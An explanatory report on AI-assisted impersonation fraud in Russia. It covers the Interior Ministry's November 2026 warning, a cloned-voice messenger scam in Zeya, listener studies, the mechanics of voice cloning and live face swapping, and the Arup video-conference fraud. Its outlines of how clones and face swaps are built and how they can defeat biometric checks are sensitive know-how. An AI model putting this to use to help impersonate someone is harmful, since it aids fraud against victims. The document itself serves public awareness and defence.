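# Deepfake and voice-cloning fraud in Russia: the Interior Ministry's November 2026 warning

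## What the Interior Ministry said in November 2026

In deepfake fraud, a criminal uses artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate another person's face or voice. The criminal usually wants to persuade someone to send money or read out a code, but sometimes wants to fool an automated check, such as face recognition in a banking app. Russia's Interior Ministry, which runs the police, warned the public about such fraud several times in 2026.

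On 15 November 2026, the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti reported a further warning, based on ministry "materials". The ministry wrote that fraudsters use AI to make deepfakes, imitate voices and substitute video. It considered attempts to get past biometric systems, which identify people by bodily features such as the face and voice, especially dangerous. It advised people to stop treating a familiar face or voice as certain proof of who is speaking, and to check any unusual request by another route.

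### The terms

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. For example, a clip might show a company's director recommending an investment that the real director has never heard of. The person does not have to be famous. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an ABA Foundation leaflet for the American public, lists friends and family alongside celebrities, officials and police.

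Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to produce new speech that sounds like that person. For example, a mother might receive a voice message in which her son seems to ask for a loan, though he never spoke those words. The prosecutor's office of Smolensk's Zadneprovsky district tells residents in *Новый способ мошенничества с использованием Информационно-телекоммуникационных технологий* that a cheap online tool can now reproduce anyone's voice, including their age and accent.

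Video substitution means replacing a camera's feed with altered or generated video that shows the viewer or system another person. On a video call, for example, a stranger may appear with a cousin's face.

The ministry's three techniques overlap. A cloned voice is an audio deepfake, and a caller who substitutes video is using a live deepfake, so the three are better read as descriptions of one family of tools than as a classification. "Imitating a voice" is also a broader term than voice cloning, since a human mimic can do it, though the ministry clearly means AI.

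Social engineering, an older idea that needs no AI, means getting people to hand over money, codes or data by deceiving them rather than by breaking into a system. An example is a caller who claims to be from the phone company and asks for the code in a text message. *Как защититься от мошенников*, a safety leaflet on a Russian school's website, also uses the term for AI-assisted fraud, including video messages that fraudsters generate in the name of the victim's acquaintances and managers.

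Biometric identification finds out who someone is by comparing their face or voice with many stored records, as when a camera at an office door picks one employee out of the whole staff list. Biometric authentication confirms that someone is who they claim to be by comparing their face or voice with the stored record for that one person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face.

In both cases the comparison can work perfectly and the system can still let in the wrong person, because a good enough picture of the right face will match the right record. Many systems therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the device rather than a photo, recording or digital substitute. A banking app runs one when it asks the customer to turn their head. Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a lawyer at Kutafin University in Moscow, said in an interview for AGN Moskva's *ИИ-агенты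 могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их согласия* that filling in a form and uploading a photograph is a different task from confirming that a living person is at the camera.

### How a remote fraud usually runs

Russian officials call fraud "remote" when the criminal never meets the victim. It usually has four steps: contact, pretext, pressure and transfer. Contact comes by phone or messenger. In the science ministry's *Звонки с неизвестного номера!*, its information-security centre warns that the callers nearly always work as a group, already know a good deal about the person's private life, and pick a moment of inattention, such as just after waking. As a pretext, the caller may claim to be an investigator with a criminal case to discuss, or a phone company employee who says that a contract is about to run out and the number will go to somebody else. The caller then hurries and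 frightens the victim to prevent them from thinking calmly. In the transfer, the victim sends money or reads out a code. The code may give the criminal access to the victim's account on Gosuslugi, the state portal for public services, and all the personal information stored there.

AI changes the pretext most. A victim is less likely to doubt a son's voice or a manager's face than a stranger who claims to work for a bank, so the caller may need to apply less pressure. Two months before the November warning, the Interior Ministry said that fraudsters may use AI-generated videos of family members and managers to win a victim's trust, according to RIA Novosti's *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ* (2026). Danil Filippov, deputy head of the ministry's investigative department, went further in June, saying that people may carry out any instruction if relatives or bosses appear to call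 with a familiar image, as Anastasia Bobyleva reported in *МВД РФ*. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it explains why investigators worry about the pretext in particular.

The effect on contact is smaller. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that generative AI reduces the time and effort criminals need and corrects human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. Russia's Centre for Biometric Technologies, which runs the state system of face and voice records, said in September 2026 that generative AI makes fraudsters' messages more convincing, according to RT's *Россиян предупредили, что ИИ помогает мошенникам подделывать голос и сообщения* (2026).

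The transfer itself has not changed, since the victim still has to send the money or give up the code. In an attack on a biometric system, however, the fraudster may only need to get a fake past the system, without speaking to the victim.

### The wording of 15 November

The TASS item came out early, and perhaps first, since Sergei Popov's retelling of it for Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, went up at 06:02. RIA Novosti published its own report at 06:25. That evening PAI, a regional agency in Pskov, retold the TASS item at greater length. RIA Novosti's *В МВД рассказали о способах обмана граждан с помощью ИИ* (2026) and PAI's *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ для обмана россиян* (2026) agree on the main points, but each has details that the other lacks.

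| Point | RIA Novosti | TASS, as PAI retold it |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Deepfakes, voice imitation, video substitution | The same three |
| Whom fraudsters impersonate | A relative, a manager or an organisation's representative | "Another person" |
| Aims | To mislead people, pose as someone else and deceive "trusted persons" | To steal personal data and money |
| Special danger | Attempts to get past identification and biometric authentication systems | The same |
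| Place of AI crime | No comment | Becoming one of the most pressing areas |
| Requests to check | Money transfers, codes, confidential information | Money transfers, codes, personal data |

Codes appear only in the advice, not among the aims. This makes sense, because a thief can use a code only to get into an account. The Russian phrase for "trusted persons" can mean people whom someone trusts, but it is also the ordinary term for people authorised to act for someone else. RIA Novosti did not explain which the ministry meant.

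The claim that AI crime is becoming one of the most pressing areas is a judgement of importance, not a measurement. In June, Filippov called the deepfake the most dangerous tool fraudsters have, but said that it was not yet so widespread and that they would use it everywhere if it developed, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В МВД назвали самую опасную технологию мошенников* (2026). Such fraud may well have spread between June and November, but the November wording is not evidence either way.

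In November the ministry added biometric systems to the targets it had described in the summer. In June, Filippov had talked about callers deceiving people. The ministry's press centre did the same in July, when it warned of fakes that work in real time and, as Lyudmila Shevchenko (2026) reported in *МВД*, sorted deepfakes into three kinds. In November the ministry described the use of AI in "attempts" to get past biometric systems, a word that does not imply they succeeded.

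RT's *В МВД рассказали, что мошенники используют ИИ для подделки голоса и видео* (2026), which retells the RIA Novosti report, dropped that word and described the special threat as the use of the technology "for bypassing" biometric systems. The change is small, but a reader who saw only the RT version could easily conclude that fraudsters are already getting through. RIA Novosti's own layout may also mislead a little. Its sentence on biometric systems comes directly before one on fake messages from relatives and managers, as if the second explained the first, but they describe different frauds. A fake video message from an employer can deceive an employee, but it doesn't get anyone past a face check unless the fraudster also presents a fake to the system itself.

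The advice changed in similar ways. In RIA Novosti's version, an image and a voice in the digital environment are not "unconditional" proof of identity. PAI says they are "no longer" unconditional proof, which implies that they once were. Popov (2026), in *В МВД объяснили, как мошенники применяют ИИ для обмана граждан*, dropped "unconditional" and wrote that they no longer guarantee that the other person is genuine. In both agencies' versions, the ministry makes the fairly modest point that a familiar voice is still some evidence of identity, but not enough when the request is odd and money is at stake.

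For those cases the ministry recommends an independent channel, meaning a way of reaching a person that does not depend on the call, account or number the request came from. For example, if a manager writes from a new messenger account and asks an employee to pay an invoice at once, the employee can ring the manager on the number already saved in the phone. Replying to the message or ringing a number given in it would lead back to whoever sent the request. In July the press centre had put the same idea more simply, advising people to break off the conversation and call back themselves. The Smolensk prosecutors suggest asking a question that only the real relative could answer, or asking for a code word agreed in advance. These tests take place within the suspicious call, so they are not an independent channel, though a family could use both methods.

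### Sources and gaps

RIA Novosti and TASS each attributed the warning to ministry materials that the agency had seen. "Materials" could mean anything from an internal report to a note for the press. RIA Novosti gave no title, date, author or department for them, and neither do the retellings of TASS. There is also no obvious sign that the ministry published the text on its own website. By contrast, when the ministry's cybercrime unit issued advice later in November on the safe configuration of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), PAI's *В МВД рассказали, какие настройки ИИ-агента помогут защитить данные* (2026) credited it to the unit's official Telegram channel, where a reader could look for the original.

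Both agencies are state-owned. RIA Novosti belongs to Rossiya Segodnya, a federal state enterprise. The phrasing of their reports overlaps closely, which is decent evidence that the ministry wrote roughly these words. It is not evidence that the words are true, since neither agency reported checking them against a police file, a court judgment or a bank's records. RT, Vesti and PAI each repeated one of the two agencies, so all five outlets relied on the ministry as their only source.

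The reports also describe no specific case, with no victim, town, date or sum of money. They give no count either, although the ministry already had one, since Filippov said in June that there had been four thousand victims since the start of the year. The lack of cases matters less for frauds on people, because police and court reports elsewhere can supply them.

The lack of detail is more serious for biometrics. The ministry did not name any system that fraudsters had tried to get past. The targets could have been the state's Unified Biometric System, a bank's app or the face lock on a phone, which differ greatly in how they are built and in what a thief would gain. The ministry also did not say that any attempt had succeeded, or how it had learned of the attempts.

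Others who spoke publicly that autumn were more reserved. The Centre for Biometric Technologies said in September that fraudsters cannot simply copy a recording of someone's face or voice and use it as biometrics, according to RIA Novosti's *Мошенники не смогут использовать запись голоса как биометрию, заявили в ЦБТ* (2026). The centre has an obvious interest in saying so. Its statement covers copied recordings, not new videos generated to order, so the centre and the ministry could both be right. Rashitkhanov, a lawyer with no system to defend, was asked about AI agents that open accounts in other people's names. He said there is too little open data to say that biometric checks at Russian services are being bypassed en masse without human involvement, and that it is more accurate to call this an existing risk.

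## Cloned voices in messages and calls

The ministry's November warning named no victims, but three months earlier police in the Amur region of Russia's Far East had described a fraud of this kind. It began with a stolen messenger account, and police said the thieves had cloned the owner's voice.

### The Zeya case

On 10 August 2026 a woman in the town of Zeya opened a link, apparently from her sister, asking her to "vote" for something. It was a phishing link, and fraudsters used it to take over her account. They then messaged her friends and relatives asking for an urgent loan of 10,000 roubles, and sent voice messages along with the text. According to Amurskaya Pravda, a regional newspaper, her acquaintances heard her voice, suspected nothing and sent money. The woman found out several days later, when people rang to ask whether someone had hacked her page.

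When the newspaper reported the fraud on 20 August, the police were still deciding whether to open a criminal case. The newspaper did not report how many people had paid or the total loss.

The regional police are the only source for the claim that the voice was cloned. They mentioned no forensic examination, so their conclusion probably rests on what the victims heard and on the woman's statement that she had recorded no such message. This is decent evidence, though no laboratory analysis has confirmed the cloning. Someone who controls an account can also resend an old voice message, but that message would have to contain a request for money, so cloning is the more likely explanation.

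Forensic experts might not be able to tell whether a voice is cloned, either. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, a study of how experts compare voices for courts and police, describes recordings that are usually short or noisy. Experts must now also determine whether a recording is original or cloned before comparing it with a suspect's voice, and the study calls reliable detection a largely unresolved problem.

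It is unclear how much the cloned voice helped the fraudsters in Zeya. The messages came from the woman's real account, in her existing chats with friends, and the sum was small enough to lend without much thought. Fraudsters ran the same scheme with text alone long before voice cloning. The voice did remove one obvious check, because friends who might have asked for a voice message as proof had already received one.

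In October the Interior Ministry warned of a similar scheme aimed at parents. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, drawing partly on RIA Novosti, reported that fraudsters imitate a teacher's voice, claim there is an urgent problem at school and ask for money or codes from text messages. The ministry said the fake could be practically identical to the teacher's real voice. Listening experiments partly support that claim, but with larger exceptions than the wording implies.

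### How voice cloning works

A recording of speech contains both the words and the speaker's voice. A cloning system learns to handle the two separately, so it can generate words from another source in the speaker's voice.

In the classic design, a model first turns the voice sample into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, called a speaker embedding. The list is usually a few hundred numbers long, and *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared eleven models that use between 192 and 1,024. Those models analyse speech rather than generate it, but the principle is the same. No single number has to represent pitch or accent. Training makes the lists similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people.

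The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

c = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Lower values mean the voices are less alike by the model's measure.

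The system then uses the description to generate speech in one of two ways. In text-to-speech, the model turns written text into speech in the target voice. In voice conversion, someone speaks, and the model changes the voice while keeping the words and much of the timing. Some newer systems don't use the single list of numbers. They treat the sample as the start of a recording and continue it in the same voice, much as a chatbot continues a text.

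The Amur police described fraudsters preparing messages in advance and also speaking into a microphone while software changes their voice in real time. A text-to-speech model generates the intonation and pauses itself, so they may differ from the real person's. With voice conversion, these come from the fraudster, whose own speech habits may be noticeable.

### How much audio a clone needs

The Amur police said that a few seconds of clean speech are enough to clone a voice. Researchers would broadly agree that a short sample is enough, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on whether voices are unique to their owners, says that recent systems need only a short reference recording. The quality of the clone is less clear, because experimenters have used very different amounts of speech.

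Tang and Groh made each clone from one recording, and the recordings in their collection averaged 11.6 seconds. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned each voice from two of the speaker's 32 recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) used about four minutes of audio per speaker. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, 2026) used at least an hour.

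Comparing these results doesn't reliably show how much a shorter sample makes a clone less convincing, because none of the four teams set out to vary the length while keeping the system the same, and the systems differ in age and design. Gohsen and colleagues used the most audio, yet their listeners caught 63% of the fakes, slightly more than the 61% in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues.

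A voice cloned from a short sample probably loses more of the speaker's range than of the basic likeness. People sound different when they are tired, amused or frightened, and a few seconds capture only one of these states. Consistent with this, when listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues heard two clones of the same person, at least three quarters of them answered "same person" every time. They were a little less consistent with two real recordings of one person. A clone seems to vary less than the original voice, which doesn't make one short message less convincing but might become noticeable over a long emotional call.

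### Recorded messages and live calls

The Zeya fraudsters sent recordings, which are easier to fake well than live calls. The sender can listen to a clip before sending it and discard it if a word comes out wrong. Lavan and colleagues screened the clips for their experiment this way because they reasoned that anyone trying to deceive people would do the same. A message can also be very short, and the sender chooses every word.

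On a live call, the other person can ask anything. The fraudster has to answer at once, in the manner of the person being imitated, and may need to know family details that a voice sample does not contain. A text-to-speech system also needs a written reply before it can speak, so a pause may follow each question.

The listening results also support this, but only weakly. In their main experiment, Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted ones more accurately. They then played 25 new clips to 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two, but with so few listeners the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggested using open-ended questions to draw a suspicious caller into a longer conversation. This may help, but it also gives a skilled fraudster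 more time to manipulate the victim.

A live call also lets the fraudster apply pressure. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on telephone scams in which people often complied even after voicing suspicion. A call may therefore be more effective than a recording for fraud, even if the recording is a more convincing fake.

### Does the clone sound like this person?

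A voice clone used in fraud has to sound human and like the person it imitates. Researchers test listeners on these separately, and listeners perform quite differently on the two.

Barrington and colleagues recruited 220 American speakers, cloned their voices with a commercial service and divided 604 listeners into two groups. The 304 listeners in the first group heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether one person had spoken both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs in which both clips were real recordings of one person, and for 83% of the pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same voice. To check that listeners were not answering "same" to everything, the researchers also paired real recordings of different people with similar voices. The median listener answered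 "same" for only 11% of those pairs.

Listeners usually accepted a clone as the same person, but only 27% accepted every clone they heard, whereas 59% accepted every genuine pair.

In results from November 2026, Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same person, they answered "different" 41% of the time. They also answered "different" for 31% of pairs in which both recordings were real and came from the same person on different occasions. Using a clone therefore raised the rate by about ten percentage points.

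The gap between the two experiments' results probably comes as much from the real recordings as from the clones. Barrington and colleagues used one dataset, for which speakers recorded themselves answering a set list of prompts. Tang and Groh used interviews and podcasts, in which a person's voice, microphone and mood may all change. A phone call from a relative is closer to Tang and Groh's recordings. People expect a voice to sound a little off over a bad line, which can help a fraudster.

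The averages also hide large differences between clones. For 26% of the pairs of a real recording and a clone, most of Tang and Groh's listeners thought they were hearing two different people, and for another 16% the listeners were evenly split. The quality of a fraudster's clones may therefore vary from poor to excellent depending on the voice.

Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not pick out the speaker's name from a list of four. A mother knows her son's voice far better, which should help her, as research on real voices shows that people match familiar ones more accurately. There is little evidence on clones of familiar voices, and it is not very reassuring. Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the listeners knew. The listeners recognised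 the clone as a fake only 37% of the time.

### Does it sound human?

The other 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. Both rates are better than the 50% expected from guessing, but one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan and colleagues found even less ability to tell them apart. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, and called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Psychologists often summarise such results with a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which separates the ability to hear a difference from a general habit of answering "human":

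d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here, hits are real voices that listeners called human, and false alarms are clones they called human. The function z converts each percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For 62% and 58%, this gives about 0.31 − 0.20, or roughly 0.1, which matches the average the researchers reported. Zero would mean that listeners could not tell real voices from clones, and the result was not significantly different from zero. When the researchers repeated the test with a wider mix of voices, listeners did very slightly better than chance.

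*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, an online game that collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Players caught 71% of the fakes, almost the same share as in a similar game in 2021. That is higher than the earlier results, but the 138 speech systems in the game included many older ones. On fakes from commercial services, players scored 61%, the same as in Barrington and colleagues' study.

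The bigger change was with real voices, which players correctly accepted 73% of the time in 2021 but only 64% in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech, not worse at hearing fakes. This explanation is plausible, though some of the drop may be because the two games used different recordings.

| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices judged real | Fakes judged fake |
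|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 | 70% | 63% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64% | 71% |

Some people seem to register a difference between real and synthetic speech even though they can't reliably tell which is which. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices, but the listeners got no better at telling them apart.

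Müller and Choong found some improvement with practice, with accuracy rising from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. However, the game revealed the right answer after every round, feedback that a fraudster would not give. Players who were doing badly may also have given up sooner, which would raise the later average even if nobody had learned anything.

It is also unclear whether older people, a common concern in fraud prevention, are worse at detecting fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which older participants did worse, but Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. If older people do lose more money to cloned voices, difficulty detecting the fakes may not be the main reason.

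### From the laboratory to a phone call

These experiments differ from a real fraud in ways that make fake voices easier to detect in some respects and harder in others. Participants in the second kind of test knew that some voices were fake and only had to listen for them, whereas a person who hears that their daughter has had an accident is thinking about the accident. Barrington and colleagues expected people to be easier to fool in real life for this reason. Their identity test is closer to a real call because the listeners did not know about the clones, and the clones did well in it.

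Two teams have tried to test listeners in more realistic conditions. Gohsen and colleagues studied the effect of divided attention, though not of fear. Their 30 volunteers judged newsreaders' voices while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button when a certain sequence appeared. Accuracy was 66% with this extra task and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra task was rather easy, though, and only 11 of the 30 found judging voices easier without it.

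Bhatti and colleagues used human and AI voices to read scam scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. Their 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, worse than guessing, and took most of the AI clips for human and most of the human clips for AI. The result is based on only 16 clips, read by two people and two stock AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. The people were acting from a script, which may be why they sounded artificial. The experiment shows that hesitation and urgency are poor signs of a real person, but it did not measure how often a parent would believe a clone of their child.

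People who receive real calls also have context that laboratory tests leave out. A mother may know that her son is asleep in the next room, or that he never calls her by the name the caller used. The Amur police advised asking about the last meeting, a pet's name or a family nickname, which works even if the cloned voice is perfect. A hijacked account can weaken this check, because old chats may contain the answers. The police also advised calling the acquaintance over the mobile network, as an independent channel.

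In most experiments about half the voices are fake, whereas most urgent calls from relatives are presumably real. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 such calls are clones, and that people judge them as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. They would catch 61 of the clones but also reject about 3,200 genuine calls, so fewer than 2% of the rejected calls would be fake. In practice people do not treat every call from a relative as a test, but someone who relied on their ear alone would have to choose between missing many fakes and hanging up on family members who need help.

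All the experiments in the table used English. A system may imitate Russian voices better or worse than English ones, and Russian listeners may notice different faults, so the percentages are a rough guide for Russia at best.

### Do fraudsters phone people to record their voices?

A common warning is that silent or pointless calls from unknown numbers are attempts to collect a voice sample. Some versions include advice never to say "yes". The main argument for this idea is that it is technically possible. If a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, a caller can get them by keeping someone talking about a delivery or a survey.

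The Amur police, however, said the voice samples came from recordings posted openly on social media and old voice messages in a hacked account. Timur Rakhmatullin, an expert quoted by the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty in November, also pointed to recordings from social media. Neither the police nor Rakhmatullin cited a case where investigators traced a cloned voice back to a call made to record it. Such calls may well happen, but the warning is based mostly on the fact that they are possible.

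Such calls would also be an inefficient way to collect voice samples. The caller gets a few words over a phone line from someone who is probably wary, and still has to find out who that person's relatives are. Gohsen and colleagues gathered at least an hour of clean speech from each of four newsreaders by collecting online videos, without contacting them. Most people leave far less audio, but a manager may have given a recorded talk, and a teacher may send voice messages to a parents' chat.

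A hijacked messenger account solves all these problems, because it contains voice messages, a list of people who trust the owner, and examples of how the owner writes to them, and it gives the thieves a channel for the request. In Zeya the thieves got all of this through one link. The one-word version of the warning is even less well supported, since a single "yes" is far shorter than any sample in the experiments above.

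Hanging up on unknown callers is still sensible, because many want money or codes. But it probably protects less against cloning than two-factor authentication, a second check at login that the Amur police also recommended. A person with public videos or years of stored voice messages cannot keep their voice secret by staying silent on the phone.

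## Faked faces in video calls

A video call may not settle doubts about a voice message, because fraudsters can fake the face as well. Software can do this live, but it is much less clear that fraudsters used it in the best-known cases.

### The ministry's three kinds of deepfake

At a legal forum in St Petersburg in June 2026, Filippov, of the ministry's investigative department, listed three kinds of deepfake: photo animation, the deepfake mask and the deepfake avatar. Press reports of the speech describe only the avatar in detail, so the other two terms need some interpretation.

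Photo animation software makes a still picture move and can match the mouth to a soundtrack, so a profile photo can become a clip of that person asking for a loan. A deepfake mask is presumably what researchers call a face swap, in which software replaces the face of someone on camera with another person's but keeps the original movements. With an avatar, according to Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, software changes the caller's voice into a familiar one as they speak, and the victim sees an image generated for the call. The word "avatar" suggests that the software generates the whole person on screen, not only the face.

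*BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual test collection of deepfakes, has separate categories for face swapping, animated portraits and avatars, and lip synchronisation, which changes only the mouth in existing footage to fit new words. These categories roughly match the ministry's terms.

| Ministry's term | Closest research term | Source of the face | Source of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo animation | Portrait animation | A photo of the person imitated | Software |
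| Deepfake mask | Face swapping | A photo of the person imitated | The person at the camera |
| Deepfake avatar | Avatar animation | A portrait or a ready-made avatar | Software, following the caller live |
| None | Lip synchronisation | Real footage of the person imitated | The same footage, except for the mouth |

The lack of a term for lip synchronisation matters because a company director's recorded talks provide the footage this technique needs.

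Filippov called the avatar the most dangerous kind because it works in real time. A scammer using a live fake can answer questions and calm doubts, which isn't possible with a recording. But masks can work in real time too. *BabelFake* includes a face-swapping program that works on live webcam video.

Filippov also said that an avatar needs no extra preparation, which is roughly right about the software. Early face-swapping systems had to be trained separately for every pair of faces, while many newer ones need only a picture of the person to imitate. But the fraudster still has to find out whom the victim trusts and invent a reason for the call. Filippov cited an expert estimate that more than 150,000 online services can generate deepfakes, but the reports do not include a figure for how many work live.

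The ministry's July warning about real-time fakes was partly a forecast. Shevchenko reported that the ministry's press centre said fraudsters "will use" them. The press centre also described a growing wave of deepfakes but did not say how many were live. The September warning was about generated videos of relatives and managers, which are simpler because a fraudster can prepare them in advance. The ministry told RIA Novosti that these videos speed up the first contact with a victim, and that fraudsters also generate photos for invented online profiles, which need not imitate any real person.

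### How a live face swap works

A live face swap combines video from the fraudster's camera with a picture of the person being imitated. It takes the features that make the face recognisable from the picture and everything else from the video, including expression, head position, gaze, lighting and background. Luo, Liang and colleagues built one such system for film and live streaming, described in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026).

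The software first finds the face in each frame and marks the area it covers. It then generates a new face with the features from the picture and the expression and head position from the camera. Luo and colleagues trained their system to produce the right likeness by using a face-recognition model, which turns a face into a list of numbers much as a voice model does with speech. The training penalty for a poor likeness is 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between the lists for the generated face and the real one, so the penalty is zero when the similarity is perfect.

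The researchers added this penalty because identity is a small part of a picture. They took 64 real videos, swapped in faces that resembled the original person to different degrees, and measured how much each altered video differed from the original. Likeness varied by more than 0.75 on the cosine scale, but the average error in the face area varied by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring the original changed it about as much as swapping the face. This helps explain why a swapped face can look natural in motion. A real person is turning, smiling and reacting, and the software changes only a little of what the camera records.

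The last step is blending. For each part of the frame, the software mixes the generated face *F* with the original video *V*:

output = M × F + (1 − M) × V

The weight M is 1 in the middle of the face and falls smoothly to 0 outside it, which avoids a hard edge. Outside the face, the picture still shows the fraudster's own clothes and room, so a person imitating a finance director also has to look convincing below the neck.

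The software must do all of this fast enough for a conversation. To keep up at 20 frames per second, it must finish a frame every twentieth of a second on average. The delay between a movement and its appearance on screen must also be short, and a system that processes frames in groups can produce smooth video that arrives late. Luo and colleagues compared several methods on one high-end consumer graphics card.

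| Method | Frames per second | Delay | Likeness (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest frame-by-frame method | 28.6 | 0.05 seconds | 0.74 |
| Another frame-by-frame method | 16.5 | 0.28 seconds | 0.53 |
| Luo and colleagues' system | 21.2 | 1.8 seconds | 0.58 |
| The slower video model they started from | 1.8 | 45 seconds | 0.73 |

A delay of 0.05 seconds would go unnoticed in the ordinary lag of a video call. At 1.8 seconds, people would start talking over each other, though a caller could blame a bad connection. A 45-second delay would make conversation impossible. Luo and colleagues gained much of their speed by recomputing only the area around the face, which raised an early version of their system from 2.4 to 6.7 frames per second.

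The fastest method also produced one of the closest likenesses, so live face swapping does not depend on the newest research. However, it treats each frame separately, which can make the face flicker, and Luo and colleagues found its results less realistic in the examples they show. A small, compressed picture on a phone would probably hide some of these flaws. A caller who also changes their voice must keep sound and picture in step, so the slower of the two sets the delay.

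Some evidence also comes from live sessions in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of automated face checks. Six people recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a live face swap. The swaps added a delay that the genuine sessions did not have. The size of the delay is uncertain because the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were. They also tested only two programs on one computer.

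### The Arup fraud

The best-known fraud involving a faked video call cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in early 2024. The fullest official account is *LCQ9*, a written reply that Hong Kong's Secretary for Security gave legislators that June.

The fraud began with a phishing email to an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office. The sender posed as the chief financial officer of the UK head office and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. China Daily (2024) reported that the employee had also received social media messages from the supposed officer and had doubts about the proposal before joining the call.

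The employee expected a meeting with four to six staff members, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, asked for transfers to several accounts and left in a hurry. Seeing this person and several apparent colleagues eased the employee's suspicions, China Daily reported. The fraudster then sent more payment instructions through a messaging app.

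Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Police received a report on 29 January 2024.

Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised its internal systems. Rob Greig, its chief information officer, suggested calling the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering", according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. The description fits because the employee had the authority to send the money, so the fraudsters only had to give the employee a reason to send it.

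### Was the Arup video live?

Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of the Hong Kong police, told reporters in February 2024 that the videos in the faked conference were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to an AFP report carried by HKFP (2024). The fraudsters had found YouTube video and audio of the people they imitated. The Hong Kong government repeated in June that there had been no interaction, and said police believed the fraudsters had made the conference from downloaded clips and voices.

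According to police, the employee watched a video, but later retellings often omit this. The World Economic Forum (2025) wrote that the employee had been talking to deepfakes, which most readers would take to mean a conversation.

The fraudsters had chosen a meeting in which a junior person mostly listens, which suits a recording and may explain why nobody noticed. Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior inspector in the cybercrime bureau, explained that subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors. He added that scammers often say they are very busy and leave straight after giving instructions, so the victim has no chance to ask for clarification.

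Baron Chan said that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an impersonation, but the government's reply mentions faked footage of only one officer. The police also said that the fraudsters held one-to-one video conferences with staff in Hong Kong, and nobody has explained how those worked. A recording is harder to pass off in a one-to-one call, so some of these may have been faked in real time, but that is a guess. The investigation was still open in June 2024, and the police account is not a court finding.

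The government described a second, similar fraud from May 2024. A fraudster posing as a chief financial officer contacted an employee of a trading company on WhatsApp and met them in a video conference for nearly 30 minutes. The employee sent nearly HK$4 million. Police again believed that the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

Both cases show that a prepared video can be enough when the victim expects to be told what to do, but neither is evidence that fraudsters can hold a conversation behind someone else's face. Arup did not involve a deepfake avatar in the ministry's terms, so it does not support Filippov's view that such avatars are the most dangerous. The speeds that Luo and colleagues measured in 2026 are better evidence of what a live caller could do now.

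### A Moscow pensioner and a fake official

Lenta.ru's *Московского пенсионера обманули на 20 миллионов рублей звонком с «главой госоргана»* (2026) describes a comparable case from July 2026, in which a 75-year-old man lost more than 20.6 million roubles. The account comes from the Moscow prosecutor's office, not the police.

The man was first told to expect a video call with the head of a state body. Using a deepfake, the fraudsters told him that transfers from him had financed crime and persuaded him to "cooperate". They threatened him with punishment if he told anyone, according to Life.ru's *Московского пенсионера обманули на 20 млн через подмену лица в видеозвонке* (2026).

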